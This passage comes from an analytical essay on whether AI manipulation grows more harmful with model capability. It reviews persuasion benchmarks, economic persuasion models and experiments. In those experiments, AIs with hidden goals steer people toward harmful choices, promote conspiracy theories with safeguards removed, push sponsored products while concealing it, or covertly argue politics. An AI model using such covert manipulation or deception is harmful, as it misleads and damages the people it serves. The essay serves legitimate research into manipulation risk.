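All of these estimates use a model's scale, measured in parameters or computation, to stand in for its capability, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in scale. A forecast based on size alone will miss any improvement that comes from better training.

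The model sizes are also partly guesswork. Unconfirmed reports put the largest models in the 2024 study at about 1.7 trillion parameters, nearly six times what the researchers had assumed. Curves that flatten out fitted the data even better with the larger figure.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were considerably better at changing people's opinions in conversation. The weaker models often hardened the view they were arguing against.

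*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine automated persuasion tests. It measures general capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. Of the eight persuasion tests that gave reliable results, five clearly ranked more capable models as more persuasive, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.90. The highest correlation came from a test in which a model argues for a political or social opinion and the score adjusts for how much further the target's opinion could move. This is some evidence that any apparent plateau in persuasion is caused by the measuring scale.

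The results were very different when the task was plainly manipulative. In a game where the model plays a con artist asking for money, capability made no difference to the score. In a test of arguing for false claims, more capable models did worse (a correlation of −0.57), mainly because they often declined. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of defending it in 64 per cent of its answers. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

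A model's score can therefore fall while its ability rises. This matters for fraud because a criminal will look for a model that doesn't refuse, or for a way round another model's refusals. The 91 per cent figure may be too high, because the claims a model agrees to defend may be more believable than those it refuses. In most of these tests the targets were also AI models, and people may respond differently. The tests' rankings differed most for the strongest models. Among the top five, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was zero. Either these models are good at different kinds of persuasion, or the target was so easy to persuade that the tests couldn't distinguish between them.

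Experiments on people have had a similar difficulty at the top of the range. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 Americans, in August 2025 and again that November after three of the four companies had released newer ones. In November every participant started out on the other side from the chatbot. The models raised the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side by between 12 percentage points, for Grok 4, and 19 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (These are shares of people, not average movements on a 100-point scale.)

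The newer models did not clearly beat the older ones, but the two rounds used different participants and arguments. Grok 4 was tested in both rounds, so it provides a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, the other companies' models beat it by an average of 1.2 points in August and 4.2 points in November. The 3-point increase is consistent with the newer models being more persuasive, but its margin of error is about 4 points.

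The researchers' instructions affected persuasiveness more than the models' generation did. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models when it had no advice on how to persuade, with an effect of 20 points. When it was given the instructions to use facts that had worked so well in the *Levers* experiments, it was the least persuasive, with an effect of 11 points. Claude and Grok did somewhat better with the same instructions. Chen and colleagues found that without those instructions GPT-5 more often suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with such suggestions tended to change opinions more. An experiment with one fixed set of instructions can therefore make a more capable model look less persuasive than it is, and an apparent plateau may only mean that nobody has yet found the instructions that suit the newest models.

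## What theory says about the limits of influence

Experiments on people can't show how far a much more capable persuader could move them, because very different curves fit the results equally well. But some limits can be established without experiments. For example, no computer, however powerful, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. If persuasion has a limit of that kind, the survival argument would no longer depend on extrapolating from human manipulators.

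### Noughts and crosses or chess?

Headroom is the room for improvement above the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly, while chess has a lot. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the program AlphaZero needed only three hours of training to play better than any human in history.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) suggests ways to tell which tasks have headroom, meaning room to improve on human performance. Some tasks have little because people already get most of the available value (a fork can't become twice as good), and others have little because chaos limits what anyone can do, as in long-range weather forecasting. Headroom is likelier where people are limited by how fast they think, where they use clumsy mental methods, or where they only have to outdo an opponent. Grace guesses that there is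 a lot of headroom overall but says this isn't obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have little room to outperform humans at persuasion, because chance affects what people decide. But live conversation also rewards speed, as AI's lead over elite debaters suggests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses the history of chess to suggest that their argument may not hold up over time.

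Grace also describes a world in which better persuasion achieves little because the other side improves too. Better adverts soon meet better "immune responses", and brilliant virtual prosecutors face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers. This could well happen in courts and elections, but it is less likely in a romance scam, where the victim may have told nobody about the relationship and so have nobody to challenge what the scammer says.

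Chess programs beat people because people make mistakes. If a position is a draw with best play, no amount of skill will win it against an opponent who never errs. Economists have found a similar limit on persuasion, starting with the case of a listener who makes no mistakes.

### A prosecutor and a perfect judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least 50 per cent likely. She is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the result honestly.

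With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then test positive. The judge knows how the test works, correctly concludes that each of them is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

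No other design can get more than 60. Evidence that sometimes raises the judge's estimate must lower it at other times, so that her estimates average out at the 30 per cent she started with. Every conviction needs an estimate of at least 50 per cent, so convictions can't exceed 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent. For a listener who would not act without persuasion, the general rule is

highest chance that she acts = her initial belief ÷ the belief she needs before acting.

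The persuader's intelligence doesn't appear in this formula. Even a far cleverer prosecutor would still get convictions in only 60 per cent of cases, or 33 per cent if the judge needed to be 90 per cent sure of guilt.

The formula can be very reassuring about fraud. Suppose someone correctly believes that one in 1,000 unsolicited investment offers is genuine, and won't pay unless she is at least 50 per cent sure that an offer is. If she reasons perfectly, she will pay at most 0.2 per cent of the time, whoever writes the messages. But if she starts out 45 per cent sure, perhaps because the offer came through a friend, the limit rises to 90 per cent.

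In this example, the prosecutor's influence also does the judge no harm. Without him, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With him, she is right about 40 innocent defendants and all 30 guilty ones, which is again 70. He raises the conviction rate from zero to 60 per cent without making her any less accurate.

The result protects the person who makes the decision, which is enough when the target of a fraud is deciding about her own savings. But it doesn't protect people who have to live with someone else's decision, such as the 30 innocent people in prison or the citizens of a country whose generals are considering a coup.

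Knowing the listener still helps a manipulator get close to the limit. If the judge secretly requires 60 per cent certainty, the prosecutor's test gets him no convictions, while a stricter test would have got him convictions in 50 per cent of cases. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can still gain when judges mind convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much they mind. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only how often the court convicts. A more capable manipulator would probably make fewer of these misjudgements and get closer to the limit.

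### What the judge has to know

The model makes strong assumptions. The judge knows the true share of guilty defendants, understands exactly how the investigation works and makes no reasoning errors. The prosecutor can't bribe or threaten her. Above all, he can't lie about the evidence or hide it.

Letting the prosecutor lie doesn't raise the limit on his influence as long as the judge understands what he is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who has to report honestly can do at least as well as under any other rules of communication, including ones that allow lies. If the judge knows that the prosecutor will say "guilty" whatever he finds, she learns nothing from his report and acquits everyone, so he loses all 60 convictions he could have won by reporting honestly.

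Lying benefits the speaker when the listener doesn't expect it. If the judge thinks the prosecutor is reporting his test honestly, but he calls every result positive, she convicts all 100 defendants even though only 30 are guilty. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case, in which a political leader sometimes dictates a central bank's reports and a firm can't tell which ones.

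So the judge's protection comes from understanding the prosecutor's methods, and a target would lack that understanding if the manipulator were far more capable. People have a rough idea of how salesmen and swindlers operate, but they would have a much poorer idea of the methods of a system that could invent new ones.

### One report counted five times

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) changes one assumption about the listener. She understands how reliable each source is, but treats her sources as independent when they are not. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, among others, have found that people make it.

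Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that her business partner is stealing. She then reads a report that doubles the odds to 6 to 7, which correctly raises her estimate to 46 per cent. If she reads the same report in five places and mistakes it for five separate investigations, she doubles the odds five times, to 96 to 7, and becomes 93 per cent sure. An independent report that halves the odds would then lower her estimate only to 87 per cent.

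Someone who half-suspects that the reports share a source makes a smaller error. If she counts the five reports as two, she ends up at 63 per cent.

Levy and colleagues apply the same idea to a decision like the judge's. If the prosecutor can present each result as *m* separate findings, he can use a weaker test that is positive for more innocent people, and the share of defendants he gets convicted is

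30 + 70 × (3/7)^(1/*m*) per cent.

With five copies, for example, the test is positive for every guilty defendant and for 84 per cent of innocent ones. A positive result should raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 30 to 34 per cent, but if she counts it five times, her estimate rises to 50 per cent.

| Copies of each result | Defendants convicted | Share of those convicted who are guilty | How often the judge is right |
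|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 89% | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 32% | 36% |

With enough copies, the prosecutor can get nearly everyone convicted, even though he still reports each result accurately. The limit of 60 per cent no longer holds. His influence now harms the judge, who is right only about 30 per cent of the time but would have been right 70 per cent of the time if she had ignored him.

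The harm levels off, however. Going from one copy to five lowers the judge's accuracy by 29 points, while going from five to ten lowers it by only another 5. A party that controls five newspapers could already do most of the damage this mistake allows, so a defender of the survival argument could say that a far more capable manipulator would add little. But few swindlers can afford to own five newspapers. An AI system that can write the memo, the think-tank study and the constituents' letters gives the same power to many more people.

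Copying is also the crudest way to exploit the mistake. Levy and colleagues show that a manipulator with enough sources can make the listener believe almost anything, including the opposite of the truth, whatever the truth is. For example, ten analysts might be predicting whether a company will survive, when survival and failure are equally likely. An investor knows that each analyst is right 60 per cent of the time, but not that a manipulator is coordinating their answers. Two-thirds of the time, the manipulator has six analysts give the wrong answer and four the right one, and the rest of the time all ten are right. Each analyst is still right 60 per cent of the time, but an investor who follows the majority is wrong two-thirds of the time. With more analysts, the manipulator could mislead her nearly every time.

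Checking each analyst's record wouldn't help her, because the records are genuine. But someone who knew the scheme would never be wrong, since a unanimous forecast is always true and a six-to-four split always means the minority is right. The same ten forecasts badly mislead her only because she doesn't know about the coordination, so this is a fairly pure case of harm that depends on the gap between manipulator and target.

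Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case. It assumes that the listener never suspects any connection between her sources, and that the manipulator controls all of them and commits to the whole scheme in advance. Real people usually have some sources that the manipulator doesn't control. But competition among manipulators may not protect them. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by the same economists, finds that rival political campaigns can still manipulate voters who neglect correlation, even if the voters judge each campaign correctly on its own.

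### Persuading people with facts they already have

A manipulator may not need to supply evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who only offer an interpretation of facts that everyone can see.

An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. Suppose an investor starts with no idea how good she is and assumes that her chance of success has stayed the same. He should put the chance that her sixth company succeeds at 57 per cent. Then someone who wants him to invest tells him that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that interpretation, the chance is 80 per cent.

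Suppose she didn't change, and 57 per cent is the right answer. The false story still fits her record better, because this exact sequence of failures and successes would occur 8.3 per cent of the time if she had changed as in the story, and 1.7 per cent of the time if her chance of success had stayed constant. An investor who prefers whichever explanation fits best will choose the false one. He forgets that the persuader picked the story after seeing the results.

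This kind of persuasion has a limit too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that an interpretation can't raise the listener's belief above

his initial belief ÷ how likely the facts were on his own explanation.

In their example, a broker is selling an investment fund that did well last year. The customer thinks that one fund in five is good, and that a fund picked at random had a 35 per cent chance of doing this well. The broker can raise the customer's belief that the fund is good to at most 57 per cent (20 ÷ 35), because a more extravagant story would sound too good to be true. If the customer thinks that only one fund in ten is good, the limit falls to 33 per cent, and no story will bring him to the 50 per cent he needs to invest.

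But if he would have given last year's returns only a 7 per cent chance of happening, the formula gives a number above 100 per cent, which means there is no limit and the right story could make him certain. People are easiest to persuade this way after something happens that they can't explain, which may be part of why demagogues do well in a crisis.

The entrepreneur example also gives a rough idea of how far persuasion can go. If the investor will only consider stories about a change at some point in her career, the persuader can get him to 80 per cent. If he will consider any story, the best one gets him to 99 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can judge stories but can't invent them, so a manipulator who is better at inventing stories would have an advantage, although in practice people would dismiss many of the stranger ones.

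Private conversations make this easier, because the story that persuades one customer may put off another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe two customers who would both invest if the broker could tell each a different story, though no single public story would persuade them both. A persuader may not even need to know which facts the target will see. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who supply interpretations of events in advance. A swindler might tell a victim that the bank will try to stop the transfer because it doesn't want to lose deposits. When the bank phones to warn her, the call seems to confirm his story.

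Schwartzstein and Sunderam's results also bear on Grace's virtual prosecutors and defence lawyers. When skilled persuaders want opposite things, the stories that prevail make the facts look unsurprising, and the listener ends up believing roughly what he believed before. If a rival tells the investor not to invest, the investor returns to the 50 per cent he would have guessed before he knew anything about her record. The two sides do cancel out, as Grace suggests, but the listener also fails to learn what he should have from the facts. The balance may also depend on who speaks first. In one version of the model, a prosecutor who speaks first can frame the evidence so well that nothing the defence says afterwards will change the jury's mind.

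Influence of this kind doesn't always leave people worse off. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish between what a listener would gain by replacing his own interpretation with the true one and what he loses because the persuader's interpretation differs from the truth. A patient who can't read a scan may be better off with a slightly biased doctor than with no doctor.

### Would greater capability find more errors?

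In these models, the limit on influence depends on the listener. If she makes no mistakes and understands the persuader, the limit is fixed, however intelligent the persuader is. If she makes mistakes, the limit depends on which ones, and in the worst case there is no limit. Whether harm grows with the manipulator's capability therefore depends largely on whether a more capable manipulator would find more mistakes to exploit.

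Suppose that a woman's decision to send money depends on ten separate judgements, such as whether the caller really works for her bank, and that she has a 5 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. A swindler who can exploit only one judgement, and has to guess which, succeeds 5 per cent of the time. A swindler who could see her mistakes would succeed whenever she had made at least one, which is 40 per cent of the time. If her chance of error on each judgement were 1 per cent, the two figures would be 1 per cent and just under 10 per cent. In both cases the second swindler succeeds far more often than the first, but the woman's error rate limits how often.

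Human manipulators have probably already found the mistakes that most people make, so the remaining ones may be rare, minor or different for each person. A human swindler doesn't have time to look for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a cheap AI system could. It would still have to detect them from a few messages, which is assumed to be possible in the models but may be very hard. In experiments on political persuasion, giving AI personal details about its audience has added little to its influence. Either present systems aren't finding many personal weaknesses, or opinions about policy don't depend on them much.

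### Refusing to listen

A wary listener can end the conversation, just as a chess player who knows that she is outclassed can decline to play. Mercier expects people to do something like this by instinct when they feel outmatched. It can work well even for the judge who neglects correlation, who is right 70 per cent of the time if she ignores every report, however capable the prosecutor is.

But then she can't learn from honest investigators either, and one who always found the truth would make her right every time. Suppose she can't tell honest investigators from manipulators who show her ten copies of each result. She should listen only if more than about 53 per cent of investigators are honest. If the manipulators could make unlimited copies, the figure would rise to about 57 per cent. So a sensible policy on whom to listen to can limit the harm even when influence is unlimited.

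To follow that policy, she has to know roughly how many of her sources are honest, and a capable manipulator would try to mislead her about that too. She may also depend on the source, like the politician who falls behind his rivals if he stops using his AI adviser. And refusing to listen protects her only from manipulators who need her to do something. The judge acquits whenever she hears no evidence, so a corrupt defence lawyer with a guilty client would benefit if she stopped listening.

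## Experiments in which the target is worse off

Theory doesn't settle whether a more capable manipulator would find more of people's mistakes to exploit. Most persuasion experiments can't settle it either, because they measure opinions on policy, and someone who becomes slightly more supportive of a higher pension age isn't worse off. But in a few recent experiments, an AI pushed people towards a false belief or a worse choice. If the survival argument is right, the better-equipped manipulators in these experiments should have done little more harm than the others.

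### Do psychological tactics add anything?

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included a product that didn't exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful emotional options included self-blame and withdrawing from the problem.

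Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. For one group, the AI only tried to help. For a second group, it had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. For a third group, it had a hidden goal and a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| What people did after the conversation | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus strategies |
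|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal did a lot of damage and the strategies added nothing, which is what the survival argument would predict. (The study's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two figures in the table, which would make the effect of the hidden goal somewhat smaller.)

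But the study was too small to show that the strategies make no difference. The percentages imply about 38 people in each financial group, making three choices each, so the gap between 61.4 and 59.6 per cent is two choices out of 114. The margin of error on that gap is at least 13 points either way. The AI with the strategies also shifted people's ratings of the options more than the AI without them in the financial scenarios, but less in the emotional ones.

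The strategies may have made some people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 per cent of those who faced the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who faced only the hidden goal.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the same question with its model Gemini 3 Pro, recruiting 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Some discussed a public policy with the AI. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. Afterwards they could back their decision with a small bonus, for instance by investing it in their chosen funds.

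One version of the AI had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another had the covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often. In the conversations about money and health, the versions also had similar effects on most measures, with a few exceptions. The first version more often strengthened a financial preference that people already had and more often reversed their choice of supplement.

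Some tactics seemed to backfire. People were less likely to move in the AI's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and an AI might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that manipulation gets more dangerous as it gets more blatant. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of skill, because the researchers changed the manipulator's instructions and not its ability. Language models are also trained on many descriptions of flattery and false urgency, so giving one a list of these tactics hardly makes it more skilled.

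### What a manipulator gains by lying

Permission to lie made a bigger difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated 91 per cent of them false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. This difference in size could easily be due to chance, so arguing the true side gave the AI no clear advantage on average. The true side did produce more large changes, with belief moving by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people who heard the case against the theory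 and 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it misled them, possibly because it was agreeing with something they already partly believed.

The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracies just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. Its success in arguing against conspiracies hardly changed.

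An AI that was free to lie did about two and a half times as much damage as one that wasn't. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The subjects probably explain the difference, since many true facts support a higher pension age but very few support the claim that the government sprays the population with chemicals from aircraft. A swindler usually has few true facts to use as well, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from policy debates to fraud.

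Costello and colleagues also tested whether the damage could be undone. They told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. One participant's belief in the chemical-spraying theory went from 49 to 99 and then down to 10.

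This supports the view that people can recover from manipulation, but the recovery may not have been complete. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far below as those who were corrected. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the correction addressed the AI's specific falsehoods rather than making the best case against the theory.

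It is also unclear how much harm a false belief of this kind does. Arguments against the theory greatly changed the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it changed them little. That fits Mercier's view that many false beliefs have little influence on what people do.

### Steering a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book to keep from a catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

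The last column of the table shows how well people detected the promotion. It is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people, with those who noticed nothing counted as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
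| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Active persuasion worked far better than a good position on the page, and the warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the chatbot's effect, measured as the increase over the 20 per cent expected by chance.

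Greater capability could matter for this trade-off. Current models have to give up some influence to avoid suspicion, and the strategies in the study by Sabour and colleagues seem to have made people more suspicious without making them easier to steer. A more capable manipulator might push as hard as the open persuader while being as hard to detect as the subtle one, but nobody has tested this yet.

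The book buyers lost almost nothing. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and the only loss was getting a book that suited the reader less well. When Salvi and colleagues offered to swap the book for $1, only about a third of people kept it, and those who had been persuaded were no more willing to swap than anyone else. About 5 per cent of the people in the persuasion groups switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar after learning which books were sponsored. A real company might do more harm, since it has a reason to promote the most overpriced products.

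### Do more capable models do more damage?

Comparing AI models under the same instructions is a better test of the survival argument than adding tactics. Salvi and colleagues used one of five leading models, chosen at random, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. But all five were near the top of the capability range at the time, which makes any effect of capability harder to detect. Each model also had only about 80 people in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

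Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material that didn't use generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. This is consistent with harm staying flat as capability increases, at least from those earlier models to Gemini 3 Pro.

The clearest experimental case of a more skilled deceiver doing more damage is the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. When both pushed wrong answers, Claude, the more skilled persuader, lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as human persuaders did. People lost real, though small, winnings by believing the persuaders. However, a second AI model did no better than the humans overall.

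Whether a model refuses to manipulate people can also affect the harm more than its ability does. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, the newer model, did less damage than GPT-4o because it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. We can't infer from this that GPT-5.2 would be worse than GPT-4o at promoting them if someone removed its safeguards.

### A threshold for harmful manipulation

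AI companies have to decide whether to release a model without yet knowing the answer to this question. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions.

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

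A threshold like this makes sense only if harm depends on how capable the manipulator is. If the survival argument is right and harm does not rise with capability, no model will ever cause severe harm through skill alone. The company would then do better to track how many people use its models for manipulation, and how cheaply, than to test how persuasive the models are. If harm rises gradually with capability, where to set the threshold is a matter of judgment, as with a speed limit. If harm jumps at some point, the threshold marks a real change, but tests on weaker models may not show in advance where that point is.

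The framework also relies on something close to the survival argument. It recommends less protection against theft for a highly manipulative model than for one that can automate AI research, partly because the harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how people would cope with manipulators more capable than any they have met.

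Google DeepMind measures how far a model changes people's decisions in low-stakes experiments and then has to judge whether this could lead to severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical capability level for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a later model against a critical capability level for manipulation and includes testing by outside groups. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the whole framework for relying on the company's internal judgment with little external accountability. This criticism applies especially to manipulation, because the assessment relies so heavily on inferring large harms from small experiments.

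### What researchers may not test

Researchers can't close that gap with the obvious experiment, because it would inflict real harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues call this indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics. Their participants therefore risked losing at most a small bonus, and the choices in the study by Sabour and colleagues were hypothetical. The trials of AI-run scams went no further than a click or a harmless app.

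People have little reason to be careful with a dollar, so the experiments probably exaggerate how often they would give in when it mattered. But low stakes can also hide differences between manipulators. Suppose two swindlers each approach 1,000 people. When they ask for $1, half of the people agree to each. When they ask for life savings of $100,000, the first swindler succeeds once and the second five times. The second does $400,000 more damage, yet they would look equally dangerous in an experiment with a $1 limit. In the American fraud reports, too, a small minority of victims account for most of the money lost.

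Researchers also keep the most vulnerable people out of these experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental health condition that might make the experience distressing. This was right, but it removed some of the people over whom a manipulator would have the greatest advantage. Even among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial choices.

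Debriefing, in which researchers reveal a deception and explain what was false, also removes evidence of the deception's later effects. Because Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's falsehoods straight away, they could not see how long the false beliefs would have lasted or what people might have done because of them. Their correction also had the unusual advantages of coming within minutes and drawing on a transcript, which let the researchers answer each false claim. The victim of a romance scam may wait months for a correction, and then hear it from a relative who doesn't know what the swindler said.

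Ethics boards also wouldn't let researchers give someone excellent financial advice for five years and then ruin them, so the danger of a trusted adviser turning on someone remains almost untested. Experimenting on people without their consent, as researchers did covertly on Reddit, makes their behaviour more natural but doesn't make it ethical to expose them to more serious harm.

Researchers can sometimes make the stakes seem higher than they are. Akbulut and colleagues invited people to donate to charities that didn't exist, and Yu and colleagues got approval to run a mock government scam on older people who hadn't been told about it. A bolder experiment might ask for a large bank transfer and stop the payment before any money moved. But telling apart the two swindlers in the example would take about 3,000 participants per swindler, and around 18 participants would then learn that they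 had been ready to hand over their life savings.

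## From laboratory effects to effects in ordinary life

Participants in most experiments on AI persuasion are paid to listen, but a real manipulator has to win people's attention. Many sceptics think the difficulty of doing so, which the engagement term in the harm formula represents, limits AI far more than any lack of skill. Ordinary life is also where to test the fourth premise of the survival argument, that AI manipulators differ from human ones only in skill.

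### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

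Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, those shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation persuaded people about as much as conversations in survey experiments usually do, so AI could clearly persuade these people once they were discussing the policy. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to do so, since someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets can easily go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

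That seems right for political opinions, but the experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of skill. The covert persuasion was scattered over two months, while the open persuasion was concentrated and more recent, so its effect had less time to fade. The researchers also didn't compare weaker and stronger covert persuaders. A more capable one might not wait for the topic to come up, and might steer the conversation from the price of groceries to trade policy without the user noticing.

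The covert effect is also hard to measure precisely. If each group had roughly 1,000 people, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is difficult to distinguish from zero or from an effect twice as large.

### Who answers a campaign's chatbot?

In 2026, many American political campaigns used AI to text voters, which provided a rougher test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots as a way to make people feel heard.

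Few voters replied. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters responded, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that in a Wisconsin judicial election, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and just over 10,000 (about 0.9 per cent) answered. Offering money doesn't seem to help much. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, describes a test in which Yale researchers used Facebook adverts to offer people $1 to talk politics with an AI. The adverts reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them (also 0.9 per cent) had a conversation of two turns or more.

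In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells the technology, gives a higher figure, saying that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that some talk to the bots for hours. But the partner also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures could be true if each voter received several texts.

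Combining these rates with Velez and colleagues' results gives a rough estimate of how many minds each method would change. The table assumes that the open conversation works as well on people who answer a text as it did on participants in the experiment, which probably overstates its effect.

| Method | Share who engage | Effect on those who do | Net change of side per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
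| Open conversation, Facebook response rate | 0.9% | 21 points | 2 |
| Open conversation, midterm campaign's rate | 1.7% | 21 points | 4 |
| Open conversation, vendor's highest rate | 10% | 21 points | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the user's own chatbot | 100% | 1 point | 10 |

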